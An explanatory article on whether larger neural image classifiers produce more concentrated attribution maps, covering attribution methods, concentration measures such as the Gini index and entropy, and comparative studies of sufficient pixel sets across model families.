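# Do larger neural networks produce more concentrated attribution maps, and does expressive capacity explain it?

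## What exactly is being claimed?

An attribution map gives each part of a neural network's input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the network's output. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and the map appears as a heatmap over the picture, bright where the scores are high. People use these maps to check what a classifier depends on, for example whether a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays responds to the lungs or to a marker that the hospital's machine stamps in the corner.

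Some researchers have reported that larger networks produce more concentrated attribution maps, with high scores limited to a few small regions. The first explanation that comes to mind is that larger networks have more expressive capacity. Neither the observation nor the explanation implies that those regions are the right ones, though readers can easily assume so.

### How a network produces a map

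A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. An image enters as an array of numbers and passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step. The last layer outputs a list of scores, one per class. Training runs the network on labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network is one particular function from images to scores.

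Two designs dominate image classification. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, layer after layer. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them. For both, "larger" should mean more parameters. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared models with between 6.9 million and 303 million parameters. But many papers discuss depth (the number of layers) or width (the number of channels in each layer). A deeper or wider network doesn't always have more parameters, so a result about deeper networks may not apply to larger ones. For example, DenseNet-201, a convolutional network with 201 layers, has 18.1 million parameters, while ResNet-34, with 34 layers, has 21.3 million.

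*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, which is a neutral input such as an all-black image. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. The definition doesn't specify how to compute a contribution, and attribution methods differ in how they do it.

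**Gradient saliency** is the simplest. It scores each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a high score marks a pixel where a small change would most change the prediction. The score therefore measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 by the time $x$ reaches 1, then stays flat. The derivative at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so gradient saliency assigns $x$ a score of zero even though it is the only variable.

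**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. The input moved by 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. But the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero regardless of how the network uses it.

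**Grad-CAM**, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, works on the network's internal feature maps, usually those of the last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over the grid to get that map's weight. It then takes the weighted sum of the maps and keeps only the positive values. The result has the resolution of the chosen layer, commonly 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, and software stretches it to fit the image. A vision transformer has no last convolutional layer, so researchers have to adapt the method; Cedro and Chlebus took their values from a normalisation layer in the final block.

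**Perturbation methods** change the input and record how the output changes, without using the network's internals. Occlusion covers one region at a time and scores it by how far the class score falls. LIME alters many regions in random combinations and fits a simple model to the results, whose coefficients serve as the scores. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, use a related method that returns a set of pixels rather than a graded map. Their tool, ReX, masks different combinations of regions, ranks pixels by how often they appear in combinations that preserve the classification, and then restores pixels in that order until the original class returns. The restored pixels form a minimal sufficient pixel set, approximately the smallest set that still yields the original classification. In all these methods, a drop in the score may reflect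 the strangeness of the altered image rather than the loss of evidence, because a half-masked photograph looks like nothing in the training data.

The phrase "the attribution map of a network" is imprecise because different methods produce different maps for the same network and image. The gradient map is grainy, the Grad-CAM map is smooth, and the sufficient pixels are scattered. These may not all become more concentrated as the network grows.

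### Three claims in one

Put at full strength, the claim is that larger networks focus on fewer, more informative regions because they have greater expressive capacity. Expressive capacity, the subject of a survey by Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, is the range of functions an architecture can represent under some setting of its parameters. The claim then breaks into these parts:

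- (a) Larger models give more concentrated maps: more of the attribution falls on a small share of the input, wherever that share lies.
- (b) The regions on which they concentrate are the informative ones, meaning those that carry evidence about the correct answer.
- (c) Expressive capacity is the cause.

A concentrated attribution map does not always highlight the right evidence. If a large network classifies photographs of horses by a photographer's watermark, its map would be highly concentrated on the wrong region. A broader map can also be better. If a small network responds to one edge of a tumour and a large one responds to the whole tumour, the larger network's map would be broader because it uses more of the relevant evidence. Even if larger models did produce tighter maps on the right regions, the cause might be something other than expressive capacity that tends to increase with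 size. For example, the largest image models have usually also trained on the most data.

Each part needs different evidence. To test (a), researchers need to measure how concentrated each map is, using the same attribution method, settings and images for every model. The models should differ in parameter count and as little else as possible, so comparing two unrelated architectures is not enough. Researchers also can't rely on looking at a few heatmaps side by side, because colour scaling alone can make a map look concentrated.

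Part (b) is harder because it requires knowing where the evidence is. Researchers usually substitute a region that people have outlined, such as a lesion or an animal, and measure localisation, the degree to which attribution falls inside the outline. Localisation can overstate or understate how much attribution falls on the evidence. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues point to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf beneath it. The leaf lies outside any box drawn around the butterfly, but it may well help to identify the species.

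The map can also misrepresent what the network uses. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) trained classifiers on images containing a covered patch that had no bearing on the class, and the gradient saliency maps still gave the patch nonzero scores. A bright region therefore may not be informative, so a test of (b) needs a check outside the map, such as deleting the region and measuring how much the network's performance drops, or building images in which the experimenter decides where to put the evidence.

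Testing (c) would require changing capacity while holding training data, training procedure, input resolution and preferably accuracy constant. Even that would not be enough, because capacity concerns all the functions an architecture could compute, whereas an attribution map describes the one function that training produced. Under Gradients and Integrated Gradients, two networks that give the same output for every input have identical attributions, whatever their sizes. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Capacity can therefore affect these maps only by changing what the network learns, so evidence for (c) has to include evidence about the learned function.

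Other possible causes must also be excluded. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks of identical architecture, varying only how sharply the ReLU bends, and found that sharper bends gave grainier gradient maps. Graininess is not concentration, but the result shows that a map's appearance can change without a change in parameter count.

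### Where the claim appears

An early example is *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), a study of how best to enlarge a convolutional network. Tan and Le took a small baseline network and quadrupled its depth, doubled its width, doubled its input resolution, or moderately increased all three at once, which they called compound scaling. Each enlarged network needed 1.8 to 1.9 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 0.4 billion for the baseline. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the compound version reached 81.1% accuracy and the others about 79%.

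To understand the difference, Tan and Le drew class activation maps (a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps by the classifier's output weights) for randomly picked images. They wrote that the compound-scaled network tended to focus on "more relevant regions with more object details". The other networks' maps lacked object detail or missed some of the objects in the image.

This figure compares ways of enlarging a network, not small networks with large ones, because the enlarged networks all need about the same amount of compute to run. It is therefore not evidence that size concentrates maps. Its wording also concerns relevance and detail, which is closer to (b) than to (a). One complaint about the networks with worse maps is that the maps missed objects, so the better map in those pictures covers more. Tan and Le do remark that deeper networks can capture richer and more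 complex features, but they offer this as the intuition behind scaling depth for accuracy, not as an explanation of the maps.

*Boosted $W/Z$ Tagging with Jet Charge and Deep Learning* (2019), a particle physics paper, comes closest to making the whole claim. It trains networks to identify which particle produced a given jet, the spray of particles that a heavy particle leaves in a detector. It compares a plain convolutional network with a deeper one made of two parallel branches. The deeper network was slightly more accurate on the three-way task, at 73.2% against 72.0%. Based on gradient saliency maps for nine jets that both networks classified correctly, the paper describes the deeper network's saliency as "concentrated on much smaller regions". It calls this "perhaps expected", because a deeper network with more convolutional layers should be better able to capture subtle features.

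That is claim (a), made in a couple of sentences with a capacity-like reason. The support is thin, since it rests on nine images compared by eye and on two networks that differ in layout as well as depth. But the physicists wanted to know why one tagger beat another and were not proposing a law about attribution maps.

Later versions of the claim tend to keep only one part of it. Kelly and colleagues state (a) most plainly. Across 15 image classifiers, they found that larger models tended to need smaller sufficient pixel sets. But they suspect that overfitting causes this, rather than capacity, and they call the large models "myopic", so they treat concentration as more a fault than an achievement.

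Others have treated the matter as an open question, as in *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?* (2023). Cedro and Chlebus test what they call a common assumption, that deeper models learn features with stronger semantic structure, which could bring their explanations closer to human interpretations. This is (b), explained by what deeper models learn rather than what they could represent.

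Researchers have also used capacity to explain the reverse pattern. In *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025), the simplest of three networks gave narrow, inconsistent Grad-CAM maps, which the paper attributes to its "restricted representational capacity". *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) found that the more elaborate of its three architectures gave less concentrated Grad-CAM maps. It suggested that complexity, meaning structural sophistication rather than parameter count, may encourage a network to rely on distributed or fine-grained features. If high capacity can explain narrow maps in one paper and broad maps in another, capacity alone doesn't predict which will occur.

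No paper appears to defend the capacity explanation at length, but remarks like the physicists' can be pieced together into an argument with four steps. First, more parameters let an architecture represent more functions. Second, some of those extra functions separate the decisive features of an input from the incidental ones. Third, training finds such a function. Fourth, that function's attribution map is narrower, because the incidental features no longer affect the output. The jet-tagging paper touches on the first two steps and bases the fourth on its nine pictures. Its only evidence for the third is a gain of about one percentage point in accuracy.

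## How is the concentration of a map measured?

Two heatmaps can look equally sharp but spread their scores very differently, so testing claim (a) requires a numerical measure of concentration. Some measures use only the scores in the map, while others rerun the network on altered images to count the pixels it needs. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) complain in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Complexity", for example, can mean an entropy or a pixel count, and Kelly and colleagues use "concentration" for the size of a sufficient pixel set.

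### Measures that use only the scores

The Gini index began as a measure of how unequally a population shares its wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked it and 14 other measures against six requirements, which they stated in terms of wealth:

- Taking from the rich to give to the poor should lower the measure.
- Giving everyone the same extra sum should lower it too.
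- Multiplying all wealth by a constant should change nothing.
- Merging the population with an exact copy of itself should change nothing.
- Making one person ever richer should raise the measure.
- Adding people who own nothing should raise it.

Only the Gini index met all six.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied the index to attribution maps in order to compare training methods. They used absolute values, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. For a map with $d$ scores, sort the absolute values from smallest, $v_{(1)}$, to largest, $v_{(d)}$. Then

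$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\lVert v\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d},$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the values. The first fraction is a pixel's share of the total. The second is a weight that falls from nearly 1 for the smallest score to nearly 0 for the largest. If a few large scores hold almost everything, the weighted sum is close to 0 and $G$ is close to 1. If all scores are equal, the sum is ½ and $G$ is 0. Chalasani and colleagues write that a map with a single non-zero score has an index of exactly 1, but the formula gives $1 - 1/d$. The difference is negligible for a photograph but not for a very coarse map.

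Attribution entropy starts from the same shares. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, divide each absolute score by the total and take the Shannon entropy of the result:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i .$$

Unlike the Gini index, entropy falls as a map becomes more concentrated. It is 0 when one pixel has all the attribution and $\ln d$ when all $d$ pixels have equal scores. A map that splits its attribution evenly over $m$ pixels has $H = \ln m$, so $e^H$ is a rough count of the pixels that matter.

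### A 16-pixel example

Here are two small maps, each with equal attribution on four pixels and none elsewhere:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In both maps each bright pixel has a share of ¼. After sorting, the bright pixels occupy ranks 13 to 16, where the weights are 3.5/16, 2.5/16, 1.5/16 and 0.5/16. These add up to ½, so $G = 1 - 2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$. The entropy is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. A uniform map of 16 pixels has a Gini index of 0 and an entropy of $\ln 16$, about 2.77.

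Map A has one compact bright square and map B has four bright specks in the corners, but they get identical results because neither formula uses the positions of the pixels. So neither measure can detect whether the bright pixels form a focused region, although the claim about larger networks is usually about regions. Scattered bright pixels can even score as more concentrated than a compact blob that contains more of them.

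Multiplying every score by 10 changes neither measure, because every pixel's share of the total stays the same. This helps when comparing networks, whose gradients can differ in overall size for reasons unrelated to focus. But a network whose output barely responds to any pixel can get the same result as one whose output responds strongly.

The Gini index and entropy can rank the same two maps differently. Suppose one pixel out of 16 holds half the attribution and the other 15 share the rest equally. The Gini index is 0.44 and the entropy is 2.05. In a second map, eight of the 16 pixels share all the attribution equally, and the figures are 0.50 and 2.08. The second map is more concentrated by the Gini index but less concentrated by entropy. A small difference between two networks on one measure is therefore weak evidence that one produces more concentrated maps, unless the other measure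 differs in the same direction.

### Counting the pixels a network needs

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed effective complexity, which tests the map against the network. Let $M_k$ be the $k$ parts of the input with the largest absolute scores. Hold those parts at their original values, let all the others vary, and measure how far the output moves from the original prediction $y^*$. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ that keeps the expected loss below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

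$$k^* = \min\big\{\,k : \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y^*, f_{-M_k}) \mid x_{M_k}\big] < \epsilon \,\big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $f_{-M_k}$ is the network as a function of only the remaining parts. The formula uses only the order of the map's scores. The value is low only if the network works with few pixels and the map ranks those pixels first. If the network that produced map A depends on a pixel in the bottom right corner, where the map shows zero, $k^*$ could be as high as 16, even though the Gini index is 0.75.

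The area of a minimal sufficient pixel set is a close relative. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, call a sufficient set minimal if no smaller set inside it also preserves the original class. For a set $S$ in an image of $n$ pixels, the area is

$$\text{area} = \frac{|S|}{n}.$$

Kelly and colleagues report this share rather than the pixel count because their models take images of different sizes. The measure requires no choice of tolerance, since the original class only has to rank first. But they acknowledge that the class may rank first with very low confidence, so the area reflects the least evidence the model needs to predict that class, not the evidence it needs to predict it confidently.

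Finding such a set exactly is impractical. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is minimal is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Their tool ReX approximates, as follows:

1. ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles, which it treats as "superpixels".
2. It makes a masked copy for every combination of rectangles that could stay visible. There are 14 of these, leaving out the empty combination and the whole image. It runs the network on each copy and notes which ones keep the original class.
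3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility score. A rectangle that is sufficient alone gets 1. If the smallest sufficient combination that includes it has two rectangles, each gets ½, and in an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023) five parts get ⅕ each. A rectangle with no influence gets 0 and drops out.
4. It cuts the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeats the test. If the network needs two rectangles together, ReX leaves one intact while it subdivides the other, and then swaps them. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.
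5. It spreads each piece's responsibility evenly over its pixels, then starts again with a new random partition. By default it does this 20 times and averages the results.
6. It ranks the pixels by average responsibility, starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in ranked order until the original class returns.

The repetition in step 5 matters because a single partition can fail. If the decisive object sits in the exact centre and the cuts pass through it, all four rectangles get the same responsibility and the search yields no information. Chockler and colleagues illustrate the gain from repetition with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. The responsibility map is crude after one round, but with more rounds it develops two peaks, one on either side of the person. By round 100 the rear tyre dominates, because it is sufficient on its own for the class "bus", whereas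 the front tyre is sufficient only with a sliver of the rear one.

The area also depends on the ranking. Chockler and colleagues applied step 6 to rankings from other attribution methods, using the same network (ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network) and the same ImageNet photographs. The average area was 3.3% of the image with the ranking from ReX, 4.9% with Grad-CAM and 40.6% with Integrated Gradients. The choice of ranking can also exaggerate or hide differences between networks. The average area for a vision transformer was about 13 times that for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, but only 1.2 times with Integrated Gradients.

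A small sufficient set doesn't show that the network ignores the rest of the image. One photograph of a starfish contained four separate sufficient sets. A network that can recognise a starfish from any one of several parts will have a small sufficient set because the evidence is redundant. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) therefore also computes "complete" sets, which are both sufficient and necessary for the classification, and notes that these are generally larger. If a larger network has smaller sufficient sets, it may be using less of the image, or it may have learned more ways to recognise the same object.

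### What breaks comparisons between models

Every measure here is sensitive to choices that often differ between small and large models. The most obvious is input resolution, since many large models take larger images. The table shows how some simple changes affect map A.

| Change to map A | Pixels | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Multiply every score by 10 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
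| Copy each pixel into a 2 × 2 block | 64 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Add a one-pixel border of zeros | 36 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Add 1 to every score | 16 | 0.15 | 2.72 |

Copying each pixel into a block enlarges the picture without altering it, but raises the entropy to that of a uniform 16-pixel map. Subtracting $\ln d$ from the entropy, where $d$ is the number of pixels, removes this effect exactly. Dividing by $\ln d$ does not, since the result still rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Pure enlargement leaves the Gini index unchanged, but a real high-resolution image also contains new detail, and no formula corrects for that.

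The Gini index has its own weakness, because zeros raise it. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so the maps look concentrated whatever the network has learned. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report the change in the index between two models on the same images instead of its absolute value. The last row of the table shows that faint background noise can make a map with clear peaks count as diffuse. Conversely, plotting software that rescales a heatmap to run from 0 to 1 subtracts the lowest score from all the scores, so a Gini index computed after that step will be too high.

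Grad-CAM's coarse grid also affects how concentrated a map appears. A 224-pixel image gives a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell covers about 2% of the image. If the same network takes a 384-pixel image, the grid becomes 12 by 12 and each cell covers only 0.7%. The map can then become tighter just because its cells are smaller. Stretching the grid to the size of the image has the opposite effect, since smooth interpolation spreads a single bright cell over roughly the area of four. Two studies that report the Gini index of Grad-CAM maps may not be comparable if one measured it before stretching and the other after.

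Pooling every map to the same units first fixes this. In *DocXEval*, a benchmark of attribution methods for models that read documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) point out that methods working on large chunks of input get lower complexity scores for that reason alone. They convert all maps to scores per word and per image patch before comparing them. Pooling also makes the measures depend somewhat on position. If we add up the scores in each quarter of the 16-pixel maps, map A has everything in one quarter and an entropy of 0, while map B becomes uniform. But if we move map A's bright square to the centre, one of its pixels falls in each quarter and its pooled map is also uniform. It is therefore safer to try several grid positions.

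Pooling scores into groups requires deciding whether to keep their signs. Saifullah and colleagues add up the signed scores within each group, then scale down the larger groups so that they don't look important just because of their size. With signed sums, opposite scores cancel. Suppose one quarter of an image has scores of +1, −1, +1 and −1, a second quarter has a single +1, and the rest is zero. The signed sums are 0 and 1, so the map appears perfectly concentrated on the second quarter. With absolute values, the sums are 4 and 1, and the first quarter holds 80% of the attribution. The same choice arises at every pixel of a colour image, because gradient methods produce one score for each of the three colour values. Averaging maps before measuring their concentration can also mislead. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps with scores (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has the minimum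 entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum, $\ln 2$.

For measures that rerun the network, the most troublesome choice is how to fill in the missing pixels. ReX uses the value 0 after preprocessing, which isn't necessarily black. Kelly and colleagues say that virtually every masked copy is therefore unlike the training images, and they take a small pixel set as a sign that a model works well on such images. This seriously complicates claim (a), because a larger model might need fewer pixels because it works better on mostly blank images, and not because it normally uses less of the image.

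A constant fill may also fail to remove information, since a grey hole in the shape of a bird still shows where the bird was. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes models that seem to base their predictions on the pattern of the mask instead of the visible pixels, and says that transformers are much less affected. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that transformers also allow a more natural way to omit pixels. A vision transformer takes a list of patches, so the experimenter can leave some out instead of painting over them. Comparing a convolutional network with a transformer under the same grey mask therefore partly measures how much the mask itself disrupts each network.

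Recent work has tried fills other than constant grey. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels, to keep the images realistic and to stop the mask from revealing the class. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which searches very large images from coarse regions down to fine ones, tested a fill that keeps a region's colour but removes its fine detail. On the same 100 product-inspection photographs and with the same network, the average search took 97.7 runs of the network with this fill, compared with 142.7 with constant grey. Constant grey also removed the colour, which made more regions seem worth searching.

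### Concentrated in the wrong place

Localisation requires a region that people have marked, which no measure of concentration uses. The simplest version is the share of the total attribution that falls inside that region. Suppose the object in the 16-pixel image occupies the bottom right quarter. Map A, with its bright square at the top left, has a Gini index of 0.75 and a localisation of 0%. A uniform map, which contains no information, has a Gini index of 0 and a localisation of 25%, because a quarter of its attribution falls on the object. For the same reason, large objects produce high localisation even when the map is uninformative.

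The result also depends on which region counts as relevant. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses artificial scenes with questions about the objects in them, and scores maps once against the object the question is about and once against all the objects in the scene.

The two quantities can also move in opposite directions on real photographs. Chockler and colleagues compared pixel sets for ResNet-50 on ECSSD, a collection of complex images in which people have outlined the main object. The sets from ReX's ranking covered 4.2% of the image on average, compared with 8.4% for Grad-CAM's. However, only 62% of the ReX pixels lay inside the outline, compared with 67% of the Grad-CAM pixels. We can't tell from these percentages whether the pixels outside the outline were a mistake or useful background.

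## What evidence suggests that larger image models use less of the image?

The best evidence for claim (a), that larger models give more concentrated maps, comes from Kelly and colleagues, who compared 15 image classifiers by the area of their minimal sufficient pixel sets. The classifiers come from five families, with three models in each. Inception and ResNet are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, and ConvNeXt-V2 is a recent convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a vision transformer designed to scale to a billion parameters.

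All 15 models had their final training on ImageNet. Kelly and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random, half from the validation set, which has public labels, and half from the test set, which doesn't. They ran ReX on the photographs with every model, using the same settings and random seed. The table gives the average share of each validation photograph that ReX had to restore before the model predicted the original class again. The parameter counts are the usual ones for each architecture, rounded.

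| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 200 | 8.1% | 88.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | 660 | 5.0% | 89.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v2 | 660 | 6.5% | 89.4% |
| EVA-02 Large V1 | 300 | 6.6% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 Large V2 | 300 | 7.0% | 89.4% |
| EVA Giant | 1,000 | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 300 | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ViT Huge V1 | 630 | 15.6% | 88.2% |
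| ViT Huge V2 | 630 | 10.3% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-152 A1 | 60 | 14.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-152 A2 | 60 | 14.4% | 84.2% |
| ResNet-152-D | 60 | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| Inception V3 | 24 | 23.9% | 80.0% |
| Inception V4 | 43 | 23.0% | 84.0% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 56 | 25.0% | 81.4% |

Across the whole table, larger models generally needed less of the image. EVA Giant and one version of ConvNeXt-V2 Huge needed about 5% of it, the ResNets 13 to 14%, and the Inception models 23 to 25%. The rank correlation between parameter count and area is about −0.8, where −1 would mean that every larger model needed a smaller area. The averages on the test photographs differ from these percentages by at most 1.3 points, so the choice of photographs doesn't explain the gaps.

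Kelly and colleagues tested whether the families differ with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which pools all the areas, ranks them and compares the ranks of each family. The differences were far larger than chance would produce (H = 1176 with 4 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The test assumes independent measurements, which these aren't because every model classified the same photographs, but the result would probably remain significant after a correction. For differences within a family they used the Friedman test, which ranks the three models on each photograph separately. The differences were significant in every family except Inception (p = 0.36). Neither test uses the number of parameters, so the tests can show that the models differ but not that size is the reason.

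As a further check, they fine-tuned the models on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of labelled photographs, and repeated the analysis on 50 of its images. The families again differed from one another, but there were no significant differences between models within the EVA, Inception or ResNet families, though 50 images may be too few to detect gaps of a point or two.

The small sets are not just subsets of the large ones. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate model from each family and measured the overlap between their sets with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for sets that share no pixels and 1 for identical sets. The sets for EVA Giant and Inception scored 0.14. They differ too much in size to score close to 1, but they would score nearly 0.4 if Inception's set contained all of EVA Giant's pixels. For a photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the models had sets that shared any pixels.

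### The same comparison within families

EVA and Inception are separated by years of changes in design and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The pattern is much weaker within a family, where the models' designs are more similar.

ConvNeXt-V2 fits the claim. The area falls from 8.1% for Large to 6.5% or 5.0% for Huge, depending on the version. But the two Huge versions have the same number of parameters, and the 1.5-point gap between them is about as large as the 1.6-point gap between Large and the 6.5% version. EVA fits too, since EVA Giant needs less of the image than either EVA-02 Large model. EVA-02 is a later generation of the design, though, so the models differ in more than size.

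In the ViT family, by contrast, the larger models need more of the image. ViT Large needs 9.9%, while the two Huge models, with twice the parameters, need 10.3% and 15.6%. The second Huge model needs more than any of the ResNets, which are about a tenth of its size. In the Inception family, the largest model has more than twice the parameters of the smallest, but the area they need doesn't differ significantly.

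The three ResNets all have 152 layers and about 60 million parameters, so they can't test the effect of size. The Friedman test still found a significant difference among them, so a significant result within a family may have nothing to do with size. This also weakens the results for ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA.

Small networks can also have very small sufficient sets. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran ReX with its default settings on ResNet-50, MobileNet (a compact convolutional network for phones) and Swin-T (a small vision transformer), none of which has more than about 30 million parameters. The sufficient set covered about 4% of the image on average across the three networks and three image collections, less than for EVA Giant, which has a billion parameters. MobileNet, the smallest of the three, needed more pixels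 than the other two, which is consistent with the claim that larger models use less of the image.

The trained weights and some of the images differ from those in the 15-model comparison, so this isn't evidence that smaller networks concentrate more. But a network with 25 million parameters can evidently produce a very small set, so a lack of parameters alone can't explain the ResNet-152 and Inception figures.

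But a network with 25 million parameters can evidently reach a very small set, so a lack of parameters alone can't explain the ResNet-152 and Inception figures.

### What else changes with size

Kelly and colleagues point out that their models also differ in input size and in pretraining, the training done before ImageNet, usually on a larger set of images. The largest models generally had the most pretraining data. A network that has learned from many more photographs of foxes may recognise a fox from a smaller part of the image, whatever its parameter count.

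The kind of pretraining may matter even more. EVA and ConvNeXt-V2, the two families with the smallest sets, were pretrained in much the same way, by predicting hidden parts of images. ReX also masks images, so its test resembles their pretraining. The table may partly rank the models by how well they tolerate masking, and the ranking could change if the masked areas were filled differently.

Input resolution could affect the measured areas even though they are shares of the image. ReX stops dividing a piece at a 10-pixel limit, which is a smaller share of a higher-resolution image, so the search can isolate finer details and may end with a proportionally smaller set.

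Accuracy also rises with size in this sample, from 80–84% for Inception and ResNet to 87–90% for the other families. This could affect the averages, because all 15 models had a larger average area on the photographs they misclassified. Kelly and colleagues estimated the increase at 2.6% (standard error 0.4%) on ImageNet and 3.3% on Caltech-256, using a statistical model that allows for differences between the classifiers. These are presumably percentage points of image area, since the raw differences on ImageNet average about 2.5 points.

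The effect of mistakes on average area is much too small to explain the gaps between model families. Ten extra mistakes per hundred photographs would raise a model's average by only about a quarter of a percentage point. On correctly classified photographs alone, EVA Giant still needed 5.2% of the image and Inception V3 needed 23.1%.

### Overfitting, or tolerance of missing pixels?

Kelly and colleagues suspect overfitting and worry about using models with very small sufficient sets in healthcare and autonomous navigation. In one of their examples, the best model of every family classified a photograph of a grey fox as a hyena. The sufficient sets clustered around the centre and rear of the body, and none included the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species.

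Overfitting usually means that a network has learned peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The larger models did better on the validation photographs, so they show no sign of overfitting in this sense. They might still depend on small details that work throughout ImageNet and fail elsewhere, but testing this would require photographs from other sources. The small sets could also reflect a strength, if larger models are better at recognizing photographs that are mostly masked. We can't determine from the areas alone which explanation is right.

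Recovering a network's original confidence can take far more of the image than keeping its original class. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a washbasin that ResNet-50 recognised with 60% confidence. A very small set of pixels was sufficient to make "washbasin" the top class, but with only 4% confidence. The set they found that was both sufficient and necessary for the class, and also restored the original confidence, contained 82% of the image. Across their networks and image collections, such sets averaged about 53% of the image, compared with 4% for sets that were only sufficient.

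The sufficient sets can also be fragile. In a photograph of a ladybug, adding 10 more pixels from the original image to the sufficient set changed ResNet-50's classification to a young newt. ReX stops as soon as the original class ranks first, even if the next few pixels would displace it. Kelly and Chockler didn't test EVA or ConvNeXt-V2, so the larger models might also need less of the image to recover their full confidence.

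### Networks of similar size differ too

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, compared how 13 classifiers combine the parts of an image, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Twelve of them have between 19 and 28 million parameters, because the researchers wanted to keep size from confounding the comparison. The study therefore helps indicate how much sufficient sets can vary among networks of similar size.

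The researchers divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for the smallest combinations of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence in its class when the rest of the photograph was heavily blurred. The average combination ranged from 5.5 patches (11% of the image) for LeViT-256 to 8.8 patches (18%) for Nest-T, both transformers. LeViT-256 is also the smallest network in the study, at 19 million parameters. VGG19, an older convolutional network and by far the largest at 144 million, needed 7.2 patches, almost the same as ResNet-50 with 25 million.

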